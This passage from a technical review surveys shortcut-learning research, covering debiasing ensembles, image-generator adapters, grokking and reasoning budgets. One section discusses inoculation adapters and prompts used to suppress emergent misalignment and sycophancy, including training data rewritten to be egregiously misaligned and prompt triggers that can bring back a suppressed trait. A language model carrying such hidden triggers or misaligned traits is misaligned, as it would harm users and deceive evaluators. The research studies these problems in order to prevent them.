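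Clark and colleagues deliberately created a case where independence fails. Their task was to classify pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They gave each second sentence a token that usually revealed the label and a flag that showed whether the token was informative or random. The shortcut model saw only the token. When the flag marked the token as random, the main model learned to cancel the shortcut model's output. On test data, it gave the label indicated by the token an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would give 33%.

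Clark and colleagues' remedy, the learned mixin, multiplies the shortcut model's log-probabilities by a number that the main model computes for each input. Here the main model learned to set this number to zero for random tokens, and accuracy with randomised tokens rose from 71.9% to 75.8%. Ordinary training reached 63.2%, and training with randomised tokens from the start reached 78.9%. But the main model can also set the number near zero for every input and learn the shortcut itself. Clark and colleagues therefore added a penalty for uncertain scaled shortcut predictions, and they chose its strength on the test data.

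### Where the shortcut model comes from

The original method needs a person to name the shortcut. In MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, a known shortcut is to answer "implies" when the two sentences share many words. Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a few measures of word overlap. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used similar features but trained the shortcut model and the main model at the same time, and prevented the shortcut model's loss from changing any parts the two models shared.

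Removing a fitted shortcut protects only against the shortcut that the developer has modelled. In experiments by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, training with a shortcut model that saw only the second sentence raised accuracy from 77.6% to 79.2% on examples where that sentence was misleading. However, accuracy fell from 61.9% to 60.4% on HANS, a test set designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut. Adding a second shortcut model, for word overlap, raised HANS accuracy to 68.0%.

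In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to learn shortcuts without specifying any. It had 4 million parameters, compared with the main model's 110 million, and was trained on the same data, on the theory that a weak learner picks up mostly shortcuts. They then examined 1,000 training examples that the small network got confidently wrong. In 43% of them, it had predicted a contradiction and the second sentence contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted an implication and the sentences shared many words. Researchers had already found both shortcuts by hand.

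The weak learner must not be too good. When Sanh and colleagues used a larger one, with 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the half of HANS where word overlap misleads, but 3% on the half where it helps and 28% on MNLI. The weak learner had learned much of the real task, so the main model learned to avoid correct answers along with the shortcut.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, ran into the same problem. Training a low-capacity model on its own and then freezing it always gave poor results, sometimes close to chance. They instead trained a low-capacity and a high-capacity model together. The combined prediction does not determine what each model learns, so they added a small loss on the low-capacity model's own predictions, which favours putting simple patterns there. They also fitted the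 final layer of each model to predict the label on its own, and then combined the two predictions with the label frequencies counted once. Information present in both models would then count twice, so training tends to remove it from one of them.

The four methods can be compared on MNLI and HANS, where all used versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, as the main model. The figures are accuracies before and after adding the shortcut model.

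| Method | Shortcut model | MNLI (ID) | HANS (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, 2019 | Word-overlap features | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Word-overlap features, trained jointly | 84.5 → 84.2 | 61.9 → 66.3 |
| Sanh and colleagues | Weak learner | 84.5 → 81.4 | 62.4 → 68.8 |
| Clark and colleagues, 2020 | Low-capacity partner | 84.3 → 83.3 | 61.0 → 64.4 |

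Guessing scores 50% on HANS, so all four main models still relied heavily on word overlap. Giving less weight to examples that the shortcut model got right scored 69.2% in the 2019 experiments, slightly better than the product. Reweighting fails when the shortcut model has the same low confidence on almost every example, because the weights are then nearly uniform.

Gains were larger on some other tasks. For checking claims against evidence, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a shortcut model that saw only the claim. This raised accuracy from 56.5% to 66.3% on a test set where the claim alone was uninformative, with no loss on ordinary data. For questions about pictures, where the usual answer to each type of question changed after training, using the low-capacity model raised accuracy from 57.7% to 68.4% and lowered in-distribution accuracy from 77.0% to 74.0%. The 68.4% includes some help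 from the low-capacity model at test time, which ruled out very unlikely answers. Without that help, accuracy was 66.1%. Using a shortcut model built by hand for the task gave 70.3%.

The best size for a shortcut model depends on the shortcut. *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared several sizes on the same claim-checking task. The largest, as big as the main model, worked best against reliance on the claim alone, while the smallest version of BERT worked best against reliance on the evidence alone. Each shortcut model was trained only on examples that showed its shortcut, which may be why a large one did not do the damage that Sanh and colleagues saw. Zhao and colleagues also found that an overconfident shortcut model can lower ID accuracy.

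Some of that drop in ID performance is unavoidable, since the shortcut helps on ID data. Some comes from the small slopes. In the example with independent errors, the shortcut model cuts the main model's initial slope towards the reliable feature to 36% of its ordinary size. Clark and colleagues also noted in 2019 that examples the shortcut explains contribute little, which effectively shrinks the training set.

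### Adapters for image generators

*Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts* (Goyal, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea inside large pretrained image generators that draw a particular person from a reference photograph. An adapter, a small trainable module attached to the frozen generator, takes in the photograph. The adapter is trained to reproduce that same photograph, so it learns to copy pose, expression and lighting as well as identity. A request for a snarling face may then produce a smile because the person smiled in the reference.

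Goyal and colleagues attached a second module during training to supply the unwanted information. In one version, this was a ControlNet, which steers the generator with maps of pose and expression. In another, it was a LoRA, a small correction to the generator's weights, which they had first trained to reproduce the general look of the training photographs. They froze the added module while training the adapter and removed it before generating new images.

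Their main control was the same adapter trained without a second module. They compared head pose, expression and overall appearance with those in the image the generator produced without an adapter.

| Measure | No second module | LoRA | ControlNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-pose difference, degrees (lower is better) | 16.1 | 13.3 | 12.7 |
| Expression similarity (higher is better) | 0.347 | 0.458 | 0.580 |
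| Difference in overall appearance (lower is better) | 0.480 | 0.433 | 0.394 |
| Facial likeness to the reference (higher is better) | 0.715 | 0.671 | 0.712 |

The ControlNet, which supplied pose and expression directly, improved both more than the LoRA did, so the information a module supplies seems to matter. It barely reduced facial likeness. Two existing systems did better on likeness, at 0.740 and 0.774, but followed the requested pose less closely. With full-body photographs, the ControlNet reduced the average displacement of body joints from 167 to 138 pixels. Goyal and colleagues tested only one fairly simple type of adapter.

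The justification from Bayes' rule does not carry over to a module attached inside a network. A product of experts adds the two models' outputs, so removing one model leaves the other's output unchanged. A module inside a network changes the inputs to later layers, so the remaining adapter may behave differently once the module is removed.

### Inoculation adapters for language models

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the same procedure to stop a language model from learning an unwanted trait that appears in its training data. They first train a LoRA on different data that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze this LoRA, the inoculation adapter, and keep it attached while they train a second LoRA on the task data, which show both wanted and unwanted traits. Before the model is used, they discard the inoculation adapter and keep the second LoRA.

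In one of their nine setups, the task data were dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful answers makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 ordinary conversations with the answers rewritten to be egregiously misaligned. A second language model then scored the trained model's answers to 48 unrelated questions.

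The comparisons included training on the same data with no intervention, training on clean data with only the wanted trait, and four other methods. One of the four, *Inoculation Prompting*, adds an instruction during training to show the unwanted trait and removes the instruction afterwards. In a toy example where every training answer was in Spanish and in capitals, training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" taught the model to use capitals while still answering in English.

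In the French setup, the inoculation adapter suppressed misalignment more than inoculation prompting did and kept a similar amount of French. Averaged over the nine setups, it suppressed unwanted traits strongly but retained less of the wanted ones than prompting did. Adding trainable gates that weaken the adapter for some inputs improved retention but reduced suppression. The confidence intervals for these averages are wide, so the size of any advantage over the best alternatives is uncertain. The comparison somewhat favours the alternatives, because Riché and colleagues chose the best of several prompts for inoculation prompting in four setups and made no such choice for their own basic method.

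Inoculation adapters have the clearest advantage over inoculation prompting when no prompt can elicit the unwanted behaviour. In another setup, the training answers were French text in a cipher that the model could not produce on request. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it never saw an unencoded French word in training.

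Two controls tested whether the adapter's content matters. A random adapter with weights of the same overall size gave about the same results as no intervention in every setup. An irrelevant adapter, trained on a different trait, reduced the unwanted trait in several setups, but by significantly less than the matching adapter. It also reduced the wanted trait. Because this adapter supplies neither trait, it should not make either one unnecessary to learn, so these reductions need another explanation.

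### Unlearned or only conditional

One possible explanation is conditionalisation, in which the model learns the trait but shows it only when something present throughout training is there. Riché and Warncke found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that even a fixed, arbitrary training prompt can become a trigger, so that the learned trait doesn't appear without it. A trait can therefore seem to be gone only because the test omits its trigger. Rephrasing the inoculation prompt during training brought back more of the wanted trait, but also more of the unwanted one.

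Prompts have effects beyond conditionalisation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts which elicit the trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did. In three 6.9-billion-parameter models, strong prompts lowered it from about 7% of answers to 0.2–0.3%. Some protection remained even when the prompt was present at test time, which would be surprising if the prompt were simply a trigger.

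The same objection applies to an inoculation adapter, since the second LoRA may depend on it. Reattaching the adapter would not test for this dependence, because the adapter produces the unwanted trait by itself. Riché and colleagues argue that the dependence would do little harm, because the adapter is removed before people use the model and users cannot restore it through a prompt. That argument covers only the unwanted trait. If the wanted trait also depends on the adapter, removing the adapter takes away some of that trait too, which may partly explain why the basic method retains less of it.

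A prompt could still affect the network much as the removed adapter did. To find such prompts, Riché and colleagues tried instructions that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. After inoculation prompting, many of these brought out the unwanted trait. After training with the basic inoculation adapter, none brought it out more than in the original model in the three main setups. After training with the gated versions, some still brought out the trait, but less strongly than after inoculation prompting.

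Riché and colleagues also had an automated auditor hold 20 conversations with each of several models in two setups, then tested every model on the most harmful prompts found. On these prompts, models trained with the basic adapter or the simpler gated version were not significantly more misaligned than the original model. They call this weak evidence that the triggers are absent or much reduced. Directly asking for the unwanted trait could still elicit it after every method and, to a lesser extent, after training on clean data.

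Suppressing an unwanted trait may also fail to produce the desired behavior. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines models that agree with users' false claims about greatest common divisors. A good answer rejects the claim and gives the right number, but inoculation prompting rarely produced such answers.

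## Evidence from trained neural networks

The shortcut part is easy to identify when it is a module that developers attach and later remove. An ordinary network has no such boundary between its structured and shortcut parts, so evidence about them has to come from the network's accuracy on different data or from analysis of its internal workings. Xue and colleagues used accuracy in two experiments to check whether training with more reasoning keeps raising out-of-distribution accuracy after in-distribution accuracy has levelled off, as their theorem allows.

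### Training with more loops

In the first experiment, the input is a row of 12 symbols from an alphabet of four. Starting at the last position, the network has to find the most recent earlier copy of the current symbol and move to the position just after that copy. For example, if the row ends in A and the previous A was followed by C, the first move leads to that C. After four such moves, the network outputs the symbol it has reached. Xue and colleagues trained on rows where the four visited positions add up to an even number and held out the rows with an odd sum as out-of-distribution data.

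The same rule applies to training rows and out-of-distribution (OOD) rows, but the split allows a shortcut. Once a network has found the first three positions, it could restrict its search for the fourth to positions that make the sum even. This works on every training row and picks the wrong position on every OOD row. Nobody has checked whether the networks learned this shortcut.

Xue and colleagues trained looped Transformers with a single block, using 15 loop counts from 1 to 48, and averaged each result over eight runs. In-distribution (ID) accuracy was close to 100% from about two loops on, while out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy kept rising until about 44. When they gave the block a signal indicating which loop it was on, ID accuracy again levelled off at about two loops, and OOD accuracy rose until about 36.

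ID accuracy does not always level off so early. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), which used tasks with up to 22 hops, training with more loops also improved ID accuracy because it let the model learn more hops.

Xue and colleagues did not separate these networks into a structured part and a shortcut part, so the structured error ε and the size of the shortcut part are unknown. They trained without weight decay, so any penalty that limited the shortcut part must have come from the optimiser's implicit bias, which they did not measure.

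### Training with larger token budgets

The second experiment used reinforcement learning, which samples a model's answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Xue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and rewarded only correct final answers. The training set had 900 questions about polynomials. For each one, the model had to find the largest root that is a fraction n/m in lowest terms, then compute |n| times |m|. For the OOD questions, it had to find the value of an expression with mixed arithmetic operations. The maximum number of tokens (pieces of words) per answer in training varied from 128 to 4,096, with three runs at each limit.

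A question counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts was correct. ID accuracy peaked at a training budget of 256 tokens and then fell slightly, while OOD accuracy kept rising up to 4,096. The same pattern appeared when every trained model could write up to 4,096 tokens at test time, so running out of tokens does not fully explain why the models with small training budgets did worse on OOD questions. Results were similar when only single attempts were counted.

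Each validation set had only 100 questions. If the true accuracy is near 50%, the standard error from the choice of questions is about five percentage points, and averaging three runs on the same questions does not remove it. The slight fall in ID accuracy after 256 tokens could therefore be due to chance, but a rise in OOD accuracy over the whole range of budgets is less likely to be.

Answer length suggests how the models differed. With budgets of 128 and 256 tokens, the average reward stayed near zero early in training. It began to rise almost exactly when the average answer suddenly became shorter, and the models ended up giving answers with little working. With a budget of 4,096 tokens, answers grew longer throughout training.

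Xue and colleagues show models' answers to a question about 5x³ + 13x² + 4x − 4, whose roots are −2, −1 and 2/5. The question required using the smallest root, −2, and the correct answer is 2. The model trained with 128 tokens wrote only "2". The model trained with 256 incorrectly listed the roots as −4, −2 and 1/2, identified −2 as the smallest, and still answered 2. The model trained with 4,096 tested candidates one at a time, found −2, divided the polynomial and obtained all three roots, although it had earlier rejected −1 by mistake.

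These answers are consistent with a shortcut, but the small budgets may also have taught the model to stop writing out its steps on any kind of question. It would then do worse at arithmetic because it no longer wrote out its steps, even if it had learned no pattern specific to the polynomials. Measuring how much each model's accuracy depends on its written steps would help to distinguish these explanations.

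*Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for robots, compares training budgets of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Here too, the smallest budget substantially reduced performance on complex reasoning, and the largest worked best. This supports using a large budget, but the comparison does not test whether OOD accuracy keeps improving after ID accuracy has stopped.

### Repetition can rule out shortcuts without a penalty

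Xue and colleagues also suggest that such curves could arise without a penalty, because repeating a computation limits the functions that a model can represent.

In one example, the inputs are the numbers 0 to 4 and the target adds one, going from 4 back to 0. Training covers 0 to 3, and the OOD input is 4. A model that can represent any function can fit the training data perfectly and return anything for 4. But if the model must produce its output by applying the same function f six times, every perfect fit returns the correct answer, 0.

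After six applications of f, every input has reached a cycle, a set of numbers that f visits in rotation. The training outputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so these numbers all lie on cycles. If 0 also lies on a cycle, the model gives a different output for each of the five inputs, so it must send 4 to 0. If 0 does not, the model must send 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 back to 1, which requires f to have all four numbers on a single cycle. This is impossible, because six steps around a cycle of four are the same as two steps, which only swap the numbers in pairs. The correct function is possible because f can add one, wrapping from 4 to 0, and doing this six times is the same as doing it once.

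This effect does not grow steadily with the number of steps k. With seven steps, the wrong answer of 1 is possible again, and with five it is the only answer consistent with a perfect fit. Xue and colleagues prove that for larger sets, the great majority of values of k can be helpful. With 2,311 numbers, at least three quarters of the values leave only the correct function.

Their other example has a smoother curve. A simplified Transformer receives the data of a linear regression problem and updates its estimate of the coefficients k times. The training problems have inputs with one of two variances, and after the shift the variance is v. Let a be the average of the two training variances and b half their difference. With unlimited data in each problem, every even k allows zero ID loss, and the OOD loss per coefficient is

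[((a − v)^k − b^k) / (a^k − b^k)]²

Suppose the training variances are 1 and 3 and the new variance is 3.5. A model that always returns zero has a loss of 1.

| Updates k | ID loss | OOD loss per coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.073 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.0093 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.0001 |

With two updates, a model can fit the two training variances in a way that works poorly for other variances. As k grows, every perfect fit gets closer to ordinary gradient descent, which also works for the new variance.

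The loop experiment also shows flat ID accuracy and rising OOD accuracy. Because it used no weight decay, it fits this explanation at least as well as the penalty-based one. Training a 44-loop network on correct answers for the even rows and wrong answers for the odd rows could distinguish the two explanations. If the network could fit both sets of answers, the shortcut would still be available at 44 loops, and something else must have kept ordinary training from using it.

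### Memorising and generalising circuits

Varma and colleagues studied networks in which it is possible to measure two parts separately. They trained one-layer Transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Earlier research had worked out how such networks do this once they generalise. For inputs a and b, the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of each possible answer c is a sum of waves,

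cos(ω(a + b − c))

for a few frequencies ω. Every wave has its peak at the correct answer, but the waves disagree about the others.

Varma and colleagues treated the part of the logits made up of such waves as the generalising circuit's output, and the rest as the memorising circuit's output. This gives a measured version of g + h, with logits as the outputs. The measurement is imperfect because both circuits raise the correct answer's logit on training examples, so some of the memorising circuit's output is counted as the generalising circuit's.

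In one run, the network fitted all its training examples by step 200, almost entirely by memorising them. By step 1,500 the generalising circuit contributed more to the correct logit, but the test loss did not start to fall until about step 3,500. The network generalised well by step 6,000. Across runs, the ratio of the generalising to the memorising logit rose by six orders of magnitude as the training set grew.

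The balance depends on how efficiently each circuit turns parameters into outputs. Varma and colleagues prove a formula for circuits that give the same logits on the training data. Suppose that multiplying a circuit's parameters by c multiplies its output by c^m, where m stands for the number of layers, and let N be the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of squared parameters) that the circuit needs for one unit of output. Under weight decay and with m below 2, each circuit's share of the output is proportional to

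N^(−2m/(2 − m))

If m is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit remains. In the simulation with two lookup tables, m was 1.2 and the memorising table needed twice the norm, so the generalising table received eight times as much weight at the optimum. With m = 1, the formula gives the tenfold ratio between outline and background in the earlier example where the outline had the smaller penalty.

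If training mixes the two circuits near the critical dataset size, where they are equally efficient, some networks should settle at an intermediate test accuracy. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums. At least six clearly finished with intermediate accuracy, and many others stayed at that level for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully.

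The critical size depends on the network's starting point. Networks trained from scratch reached a test accuracy of about 70% with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had already generalised and were then trained on less data kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the concept of a critical size is oversimplified, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds.

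Weight decay also affects how quickly a network generalises. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a formula to 297 runs and found that the time to generalisation is inversely proportional to weight decay raised to the power 0.64. Increasing weight decay tenfold therefore cuts the time by about three quarters.

The theory is less able to explain the counterexamples mentioned earlier, in which networks generalise late without weight decay. Varma and colleagues call their explanation incomplete for this reason and suggest that gradient descent may similarly favour efficient circuits. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports more such cases on modular arithmetic, again with a rising parameter norm. Late generalisation therefore does not require a falling norm, but efficiency could still be the reason for it. Without weight decay, a network can keep lowering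 its loss by enlarging its logits, so its norm can rise even as it produces more output per unit of norm.

### Generalising to new examples but not to a shift

A circuit that generalises is not necessarily a structured part. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on invented facts and on conclusions that combine two facts. For example, if we know who a person's wife is and when she was born, we can conclude what year that person's wife was born. The in-distribution (ID) test used new conclusions from facts that also appeared in training conclusions. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used conclusions from facts that the network had seen only on their own.

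In the main run, the network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on the in-distribution test was at most 9.2%. In-distribution accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. The network never succeeded on the out-of-distribution test, even after two million steps.

Wang and colleagues traced the network's internal activity and found that the lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers look up the second. The network therefore needs a second copy of a fact in its upper layers to use that fact in the second step. Storing this copy lowers the training loss only if the fact appears in the second step during training, and the OOD facts never do. For this shift, the generalising circuit has low ID loss and high OOD loss, so a class that contains it has a large transfer constant γ.

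The experiments also changed the idea of a critical dataset size, because the speed of generalisation depended on the number of conclusions per fact in training, and adding facts and conclusions in the same proportion made no difference. With 7.2 conclusions per fact, a memorising circuit must store 8.2 items per fact, while the generalising circuit stores at most two. This agrees with the efficiency explanation for modular addition.

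Wang and colleagues suggest that reusing layers would help, because the second step could then use facts stored for the first. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) tested Transformers whose upper half repeats the parameters of the lower half. Models with more layers generalised better to out-of-distribution questions, while one with four layers reached only about 10% on one out-of-distribution test. The models differed in the size of the repeated block, so comparing them does not show the effect of repeating the same block more often.

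### Does ordinary training penalise shortcuts more?

In modular addition, weight decay favours the structured part because memorising each example requires large weights. Many shortcuts require much smaller ones. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) added a shortcut to CIFAR-10 photographs from ten classes and varied how well the shortcut predicted the label, keeping weight decay at 0.1.

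| Correlation of shortcut with label | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.2% |
| 0.8 | 74.8% |
| 0.95 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 10.2% |

When the shortcut predicted the label perfectly, the networks did no better than guessing on clean pictures. Either recognising the objects incurred a larger penalty than using the shortcut, or training never reached the better solution. Changing the strength of weight decay had a limited effect. At a correlation of 0.95, accuracy on clean pictures peaked at about 58% with intermediate weight decay. With less, the networks kept relying on the shortcut, and with more, they learned both the shortcut and the objects less well.

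The penalty on a shortcut also depends on the optimiser and on how the shortcut appears in the input. *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a ridge penalty and AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately. The shortcut was either a patch on four input coordinates or a faint tint over 196, with the same total size. At the same training loss, AdamW performed much better than SGD when the patch was reversed, but much worse when the tint was reversed.

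This may be because AdamW limits the size of each weight separately, as earlier theory shows it does under certain conditions. Consider a shortcut of total size 1 spread evenly over n coordinates, so that each has size 1/√n. If no weight can exceed w, a linear unit can produce an output of at most w√n from these coordinates, which is 2w for the patch and 14w for the tint. A ridge penalty limits the sum of the squared weights, so it allows the same maximum output in both cases.

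The learning rate can matter as much as an explicit penalty. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* used mostly image tasks where the spurious feature disagreed with the label in 2.5% or 10% of training examples. In one task, each picture contained two handwritten digits, and the network had to identify the dimmer one, which the brighter one usually matched. Networks trained with larger learning rates were more accurate when the spurious feature no longer matched the label. In a comparison on one type of network, raising the learning rate worked about as well as or better than changing the batch size, the momentum, the loss function or the explicit penalties on weights.

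The proposed reason is that networks tend to learn the spurious feature first. A large learning rate quickly makes their outputs larger, so they become confidently wrong on the examples where that feature misleads. Suppose 2.5% of examples are of this kind and a two-class network follows only the spurious feature. These examples contribute 7% of the total slope of the logistic loss when the network's log-odds for its predicted label are 1, and 79% when they are 5. In the second case, training mostly acts to correct the shortcut. Consistent with this explanation, the networks in which misleading examples reached the largest share of the loss during training were also the most accurate on balanced test data.

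This mechanism works only when the shortcut fails on some training examples, so it could not help with the perfect shortcut in the CIFAR-10 experiment, or with a shortcut that works on every even row in the loop experiment. It changes the path that training takes, not how heavily the training objective penalizes shortcuts. Theorem 3.5 does not describe that path.

### Longer reasoning at test time

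The token-budget experiment changed how long a model could reason in training. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) defines the training budget and the test budget separately, and their effects can differ. Increasing the test budget does not change the trained parameters, so it cannot change how training divided the fit between the structured part and the shortcut part.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where longer reasoning makes answers worse. In one task, language models predicted the grades of 500 students from details such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor; its correlation with grades was 0.73. Without examples to learn from, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study time when it answered immediately. As its reasoning grew longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and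 its error rose.

When Gema and colleagues varied how much reasoning they asked for, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse with more reasoning, while Qwen3-32B improved and several models showed no clear trend. In a second version, they let the models decide how long to reason, sampled five answers per student and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. Only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly did worse when they reasoned for longer. This comparison is harder to interpret, because a model may write more when its reasoning is already going badly.

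Giving the models 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades largely removed the problem, and Claude Opus 4's predictions stayed closely tied to study time at every reasoning length. Without such examples, the models had only their priors about students, and longer reasoning gave them more opportunity to find plausible uses for weak features. This result is compatible with the finding that a larger training budget can improve out-of-distribution accuracy.

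### A lower bound from information theory

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that rewarding only final answers leads language models to shortcuts however much data they train on. They assume that, in training, the reasoning needed for a correct answer adds no information about the reward once the shortcut is known, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. They conclude from these assumptions that training favours a model that uses the shortcut alone.

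The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. If the shortcut and the reasoning always give the same answer in training, each makes the other redundant, so the first assumption cannot determine which one a model learns. A feature that is easier to learn does not necessarily dominate at the end of training. In modular addition, the generalising circuit develops more slowly but eventually dominates.

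Their lower bound is

OOD loss ≥ (1 − η) · m

where η is the share of shifted questions on which the shortcut still works, and m is the least average loss on the others. The proof begins with a model whose answer depends only on the shortcut. The bound is then immediate, because the loss on the questions where the shortcut fails is part of the total. It does not depend on the number of training examples because the proof has already assumed that no amount of data changes what the model uses. In the digit experiments by Marty and colleagues, where colour predicted the label less well than shape, more data did make networks switch to shape.

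The bound of Chen and colleagues has no term for a structured part. Theorem 3.5 assumes less because it allows the structured part to contribute, and the theorem's lower bound falls as that part improves.

One study compares rewards for final answers with rewards for each step. It uses 472 mathematics problems rewritten with changed rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. The shortcut on these problems is to apply the usual rules from memory.

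| Model | Rewarded for | Usual rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Final answer | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Each step | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Final answer | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Each step | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Final answer | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Each step | 47.8% | 36.8% |

The two kinds of reward gave similar accuracy under the usual rules but very different accuracy under the changed ones. Models rewarded for final answers often restated a new rule correctly and then calculated with the old one. Rewarding each step left the models much less dependent on this shortcut. The comparison does not show that rewarding final answers created the shortcut, because the models had learned the old rules before this training began. Rewarding each step also requires a way to check the steps, which Chen and colleagues note is expensive and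 may be impossible when nobody knows what the correct steps are.
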